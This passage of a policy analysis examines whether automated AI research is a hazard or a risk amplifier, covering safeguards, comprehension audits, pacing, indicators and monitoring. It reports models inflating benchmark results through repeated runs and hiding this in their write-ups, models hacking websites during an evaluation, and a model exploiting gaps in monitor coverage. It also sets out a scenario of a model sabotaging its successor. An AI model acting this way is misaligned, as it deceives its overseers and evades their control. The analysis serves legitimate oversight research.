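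The company also uses methods suited to a risk factor. It may test models more often or lower the scores that trigger a closer look if the pace of progress is reducing its margin of safety.

Google DeepMind's rules are less strict in practice than the table suggests. The company can accept weaker security if it matches what other companies give similar models, so it needn't adopt level 4 if nobody else does. The review doesn't apply to "further development", so the company can keep training a model it hasn't yet approved for internal use. The company also grants that approval itself. This is probably good enough if automation only amplifies other risks, because most of the harm would come later and other people would have a chance to prevent it. But if automation is itself a hazard, only people inside the company could stop it, and the company may be racing its rivals.

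### Four safeguards

Some proposals make sense on both views. Clymer and colleagues recommend four safeguards, which they consider the bare minimum:

1. Developers thoroughly understand how their models are trained and tested, and why they believe them to be safe.
2. Developers can detect AI agents that seriously misuse the company's computing power, for example by starting a training run nobody authorised.
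3. Developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that comes out of AI-accelerated research.
4. Developers protect their most important software against theft, both by people and by the AI systems themselves.

The first two deal with automation itself, and Clymer and colleagues want them in place by the time AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering. Staff would inspect training data and experimental code for signs of sabotage, and the company would not rely on an AI system to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. If an agent behaved suspiciously, the company would restrict its access or shut it down. The other two deal with speed and theft, and should be ready before AI can rapidly produce catastrophic capabilities.

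Clymer and colleagues call these deadlines "communication tools, not triggers for action" because most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare. A company that began preparing when the paper appeared in 2025 would finish in 2027 at the earliest. If it waited for clear evidence of danger, its safeguards would be ready two years late.

The third safeguard also needs a government that can respond. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before their public release and had no way to track companies' internal models. They suggest continuous testing of internal models, interviews with technical staff, and perhaps new legal powers to intervene quickly, without which a government could receive an alarming report and be unable to act on it.

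Misclassifying automation does little damage as long as a company adopts all four duties. If automation turns out to be only an amplifier, the company has used some staff time looking for sabotage that didn't happen, and it still has good security. A mistake is more dangerous if a company or regulator uses the classification to choose between the duties. Someone convinced that automation is a risk factor might keep the reporting and the security and drop the first two, which are the ones that could catch a misaligned model as it shaped its successor.

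### An oral examination for researchers

The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would let outsiders check the first safeguard. Auditors with the technical skill of subject experts work inside the company for months. They pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and call in the researchers responsible for it at short notice. The researchers explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The researchers can use AI to find and display documents but not to answer questions.

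The researchers pass, pass with conditions or fail. If they fail, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal testing, until the researchers can show that they understand the work. The pause continues during an appeal. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues don't want failure to affect anyone's performance review, since frightened researchers would hide what they don't know.

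The company doesn't need to audit everything. If a fraction f of its projects would fail, and the auditors choose n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits will find at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding any, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. Audits are therefore a good way to detect that understanding has broken down across a company, but they are unlikely to catch a single experiment that a model has sabotaged. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing projects where people seem to have reviewed little of the code.

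Bodkin and colleagues require researchers to understand a project's design, code and process deeply, but don't expect them to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour better than the field as a whole can. A team could honestly meet this requirement even if the model it was building had a hidden goal.

The developer would have to give the auditors access and comply with their findings. OpenAI and Anthropic have already committed to embedding outside auditors. A regulator or accrediting body would oversee the auditors' work. Audits could begin at any level of automation, which is an advantage over rules that apply only after a threshold is reached. They could also gain legal force in Illinois, because a company that included them in its safety framework would have to show its yearly auditor that it had carried them out.

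These audits are one of the best-targeted duties available if the hazard view is right because people are losing track of the research, but they do nothing to stop one company or state from getting too far ahead. They also do little about the risks in the amplifier view, since a company whose staff understood everything could pass every audit and still produce a dangerous model before the vaccine plants were ready.

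### Pacing

Pacing acts directly on the speed of AI development, unlike an audit. In their July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP identifies three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that having the option to pace it is a good response. The letter contains no detailed argument for any of them, and it could support anything from better monitoring to a ban.

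IFP proposes a conditional version. The government would identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power out of those activities. The company could use these resources to serve customers, develop new applications, or do research that makes models safer or society more resilient.

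This combines the two sets of duties. The threshold and the limit apply to the research, as they would for a hazard, but no duty takes effect until someone has shown that the danger is severe. Some of the resources go towards the defences recommended under the amplifier view.

IFP points out that paced research could still be much faster than today's. In the earlier invented example, full automation cut the time to build an AI system from ten years to one, but the safety work took 2.8 years. If the company slowed down just enough to finish both together, it would still build the system about 3.6 times as fast as it does now. Unlimited computing power for safety would raise that only to five times, because two years of the safety work depend on human judgement.

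But the right pace depends on the danger being considered. In another earlier example, a model that could help make a pathogen was 24 months away, and the vaccine plants would take 18 months to build. Research at 3.6 times today's pace would produce that model in under seven months, leaving society exposed for more than 11 months until the plants were ready. To avoid any exposure, research could go only a third faster than today. Treating automation as only a risk factor can therefore lead to a stricter speed limit than fear of losing control does, unless the government can build the plants sooner.

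Bodkin and colleagues describe a blunter version of pacing that would cap the computing power for research on capabilities and make a company wait before it used a new model for AI research. A wait of three months would allow at most four generations of AI improving AI in a year, however capable the models became. Such a rule is simple and doesn't depend on anyone estimating the danger correctly, but it would hold back useful research if automation turned out to be fairly safe.

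IFP worries about that mistake. It wants governments to begin with measures that are worth having even if the risks prove small, don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and don't create a regulator others could easily misuse. For example, it recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and investing in defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. Supporters of the amplifier view would want most of these measures anyway.

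If AI research automation is a hazard in its own right, IFP's incentives to slow down may be too weak, because a company that thinks it is months from an unbeatable lead has little reason to accept them. Slowing down also fails if a rival country carries on, so IFP recommends research on ways to verify an agreement, including a data centre built so that outsiders can check what its chips are doing. Until such verification works, each government would have to rely on the other's word or on its own spies.

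IFP also wants the US to extend its lead in AI, partly through tighter chip controls, to give it more time and leverage to manage the risks. This makes sense if the main danger is having too little time, since a country that is well ahead can slow down without falling behind. But a growing lead could also let one state escape every check on its power, or frighten a rival into attacking first. If those are the dangers that make automation a hazard, extending the lead would make them worse.

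## What evidence each classification would need

Under IFP's version of pacing, no company has to slow down until someone has shown that the danger is severe. The evidence needed depends on the classification. A regulator who treats AI research automation as a hazard has to describe a credible path from the research to a catastrophe and estimate how likely each step is. One who treats it as a risk factor has to show how much it changes other risks, such as cyberattacks.

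### Two burdens of proof

Suppose the feared path is that a misaligned model sabotages its successor. The model must have a hidden goal and an opportunity to tamper with the new model, nobody must notice, and the new model must become capable enough to resist correction:

probability of catastrophe = chance of a hidden goal × chance of an opportunity × chance that nobody notices × chance that the successor escapes control

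Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. With invented probabilities of 10%, 50%, 20% and 10%, the chance of all four steps happening is 0.1%. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, that chance could be anywhere from 0.006% to 1.6%. A government might ignore a risk of 0.006% but halt the research over one of 1.6%. Estimating the steps well enough to act on them is therefore a harder part of this burden than describing a credible path.

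Classifying automation as a risk factor also requires several kinds of evidence. The regulator needs to measure how fast AI is improving, estimate how fast it would improve without automation, and show that faster progress raises the risk of harm. Without the estimate, the regulator can't tell whether automation has sped up progress at all. Even proof that automation had doubled the speed of AI progress wouldn't establish whether anyone was in more danger, which is why the link to harm is needed too.

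Meeting one burden doesn't meet the other, since sabotage doesn't require faster research, and faster research can help criminals without any sabotage.

### Fourteen indicators

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. The table sorts them by the burden they would help meet.

| What a regulator needs to know | Indicators | Burden |
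|---|---|---|
| Would a model sabotage research? | Tests for misaligned behaviour; count of real attempts at subversion | Hazard |
| Would it have the opportunity? | List of actions AI may take without approval; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Hazard |
| Would anyone notice? | Staged sabotage to test the company's monitoring; later checks of AI work for defects | Hazard |
| How fast is AI improving? | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score | Risk factor |
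| Is automation the cause? | Compute as a share of research spending; how the company divides its compute; staff estimates of time saved | Risk factor |
| How much of the research can AI do, and how much do people still do? | Tests of AI research skill; trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams; how researchers spend their time; number and performance of researchers | Both |
| How much worse do other hazards become? | None | Risk factor |

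Most of these indicators can mislead on their own. In a staged sabotage test, staff tell a model to corrupt an experiment and see whether the company's monitoring catches it. This doesn't show whether a model would try it unprompted. A count of real sabotage attempts includes only those somebody detected. The number of researchers might rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable while a few essential tasks still need them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend reading the indicators together. For example, they would worry if AI took a larger part in important decisions while its work became more prone to defects.

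The evidence needed to classify AI research automation as a hazard is mostly harder to get than the evidence needed to classify it as a factor that raises other risks. Companies already know how many researchers they employ and how much they spend on compute. They would have to build a safe copy of their research systems to run staged sabotage tests, and track which parts of their work AI had written to check old work for defects. The results could also embarrass them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive indicators to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

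### How much research AI can do

The companies' own figures mostly measure ability. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Staff chose which tasks to give the agents, so part of the rise could come from staff learning which tasks agents do well.

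It is also unclear how much extra research resulted. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and that the increase accompanied greater use of agents. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company's researchers also had much more compute by then, which would have let them run more experiments anyway.

Agents do much worse when they have to come up with the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent something as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human scientists had recently published a paper on the method, which neither model had seen.

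On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when scores were compared after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, still failed to match its result. Implementing a good idea therefore seems to be an obstacle, as well as coming up with one.

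One training method is a small sample, but other tests of open-ended work have similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

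Forecasts based on standard tests may therefore exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from test scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own research and 41 times as long as Google found.

None of this rules out a large acceleration. Agents that can't invent a training method can still save researchers weeks of programming, time the researchers can spend on ideas. Finding out whether this happens requires measuring the speed of AI progress itself.

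### From a staff survey to a factor of two

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

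METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey was little use for this purpose. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Employees were also told, in the survey's title and introduction, that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a threshold. The label on the key question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged low answers.

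Five of the 16 gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because AI couldn't fully automate research. METR's most important objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, was that progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis, even with people still choosing the direction. Anthropic's argument therefore addressed whether AI could replace its researchers, but not whether AI was making other risks arrive sooner.

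METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A regulator who had seen only Anthropic's report would have had much less reason to accept that conclusion.

By August, Anthropic had more evidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's main software, and that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had also built a test, CoBench, from technical problems its staff had already solved. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, an unreleased model found the underlying cause of 62.8% of the problems, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).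 Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

The gap between the two models may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which lowered that model's score. Finding the cause of a known problem is also only part of a researcher's job.

There was less evidence on other fields. Anthropic's estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from an interview with one person.

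In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it meant overall.

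The width of METR's range matters because its top, a threefold speed-up, is close to the bottom of the range that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic regards a doubling of the pace as an early warning, and worries most about compounding progress that would improve AI within a year as much as a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in computing power would. It estimates that a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase, so that range corresponds to between a little over three (9³ = 729) and about ten and a half normal years of progress. A steady threefold speed-up would still be less alarming than one that kept growing.

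### Has AI progress sped up?

Measurements of the industry as a whole seem to conflict. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was improving at an accelerating rate. The length of task that models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. But as of August, Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, which is fast but shows no recent acceleration.

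Both findings could be right. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. If the shorter doubling time also began with reasoning models, the two organisations are describing the same change, and Anthropic's trend is steeper mainly because it starts earlier.

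The result depends heavily on the baseline. A regulator would find that AI was improving 2.3 times as fast if they compared today's progress with the 6 points a year, but would find no change if they used the 14 points a year. Automation can hardly explain the difference between those two rates, because AI led only about 1% of Anthropic's research tasks as late as March 2026.

Epoch AI's straight line is also compatible with METR's finding. A company can speed up without changing the industry's trend if it is catching up with its rivals or doesn't release its best models. A short acceleration is hard to detect, too. Epoch AI's margin of error for one early reasoning model, o1-mini, spans about 5 points. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the best score after three months would be only 3.5 points higher than expected. The difference would take at least four or five months to exceed that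 margin.

Even a clear jump may have a cause other than AI's help with research. Claude Mythos Preview was several months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's version of the index, but the company doesn't think that help caused the jump. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

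### Would anyone notice sabotage?

None of these measurements of speed helps much to show that AI research automation is a hazard in its own right, which depends on what models would do and whether people would catch them. Epoch AI's test unexpectedly produced some evidence on both. Sol and Fable 5 struggled to make progress, and both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their results look better. The records show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

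Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, it shows that AI systems can give a misleading account of their own research. It doesn't show that a model would sabotage a successor, and the researchers did find the problem. But they were checking two projects very carefully, and a company's staff may have thousands to check.

According to Anthropic's August report, AI monitors scan much of what the company's models do internally, a second stage filters out false alarms, and staff then review about 50 cases a week by hand. Mowshowitz notes that the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two of Anthropic's tests it also threw out most of the real problems.

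That could still be enough to catch a model that misbehaves repeatedly. If the monitoring misses 60% of attempts at random, it has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts (1 − 0.6¹⁰). But a model that worked out what the monitors don't cover could misbehave only there, and Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model might be able to predict some of the gaps.

Anthropic has also missed a large problem before. During one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the "nobody notices" step of the path is plausible. There is much less evidence about whether any current model has a lasting hidden goal, which is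 the first step.

### The missing link

The measurements so far cover how much research AI can do, how fast AI is improving and, to a lesser extent, how well people oversee it. Hardly any show whether automating AI research has made a pandemic, a cyberattack or another downstream hazard worse.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) comes closest to linking automated research to harm. In it, the company examines real cases of people misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and tries to estimate how much more harm they did than they could have done without AI. That connects the harm to AI but not to automated research, because a criminal might have had the same help from a model developed without automated research, perhaps a few months later.

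For cyberattack, a study could supply the link in three steps:

1. The developer estimates when each of its models would have been ready if AI had not helped with the research.
2. Testers run each model against copies of real company networks as they stood in different months, to find out how quickly defences catch up.
3. Insurers and security agencies supply the number of attacks and the cost of a successful one.

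To see how the results would fit together, suppose criminals attack a group of hospitals 100 times a month, 10% of attacks succeed, and each successful attack does $1 million in damage. A new model would raise the success rate to 30%, or to 12% once the hospitals had upgraded their systems. Without automation, the model would arrive in 12 months, just as the hospitals finished upgrading. The table shows the extra damage over those 12 months if automation speeds up AI progress by the low, middle or high figure in METR's range.

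| Speed-up | Model arrives after | Extra damage if upgrades take 12 months | Extra damage if upgrades take 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 9.2 months | $55 million | $19 million |
| 2 times | 6 months | $120 million | $84 million |
| 3 times | 4 months | $160 million | $124 million |

In these made-up figures, uncertainty about the speed-up alone makes the damage uncertain by a factor of almost three, but finishing the upgrades two months earlier saves $36 million in every row. A regulator could therefore justify helping the hospitals before anyone knew how fast AI research was going. To justify slowing the research, the regulator would need a much better estimate of the speed-up and of how much automation contributed to it.

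The same study would be much harder in biology because there are too few attacks to count. Researchers could still estimate how many months a dangerous model would arrive before vaccine plants or better DNA screening were ready, but they would have to guess how many people would die in that time.

No single organisation has all the data. AI companies know how their models were developed and how much compute and AI labour went into them. Insurers, hospitals and security agencies know more about the damage. Anthropic has some of both kinds of data, since it studies how much AI speeds up its own research and how its models are misused, but it can't see what criminals do with a rival's model or one they have downloaded. A government body could combine the records in confidence, though the summaries companies send under state reporting laws aren't detailed enough for this.

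### What to do in the meantime

Such a study might take a year or more, and AI research could change a great deal by then. Toner and colleagues concluded that the mere possibility of extreme acceleration justified preparing now. A regulator's first step would depend on the classification.

A regulator who considers automation a hazard would act on the most plausible path to harm without waiting for a reliable estimate of its probability, and would make the company prove that the path was blocked. For example, the company could freely use agents for ordinary experiments, but would have to pass a staged sabotage test before letting them change a successor model's training data without approval. If its monitoring caught only half of the staged attempts, a person would have to keep approving those changes. This would slow some useful research, and might bring no benefit if no model ever tried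 to sabotage anything.

A regulator who considers automation a risk factor would let the research continue, collect monthly figures on its speed, and start with defences worth having at any plausible speed, such as the hospital upgrades. The regulator would need strong evidence of harm before limiting the research itself. If a model sabotaged its successor in the meantime, the regulator would probably not detect it from the speed figures.

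Both regulators should soon collect evidence of what automation adds. A company can measure this by having staff do a random sample of research tasks without AI, but that may not be possible later if its researchers forget how to work that way.
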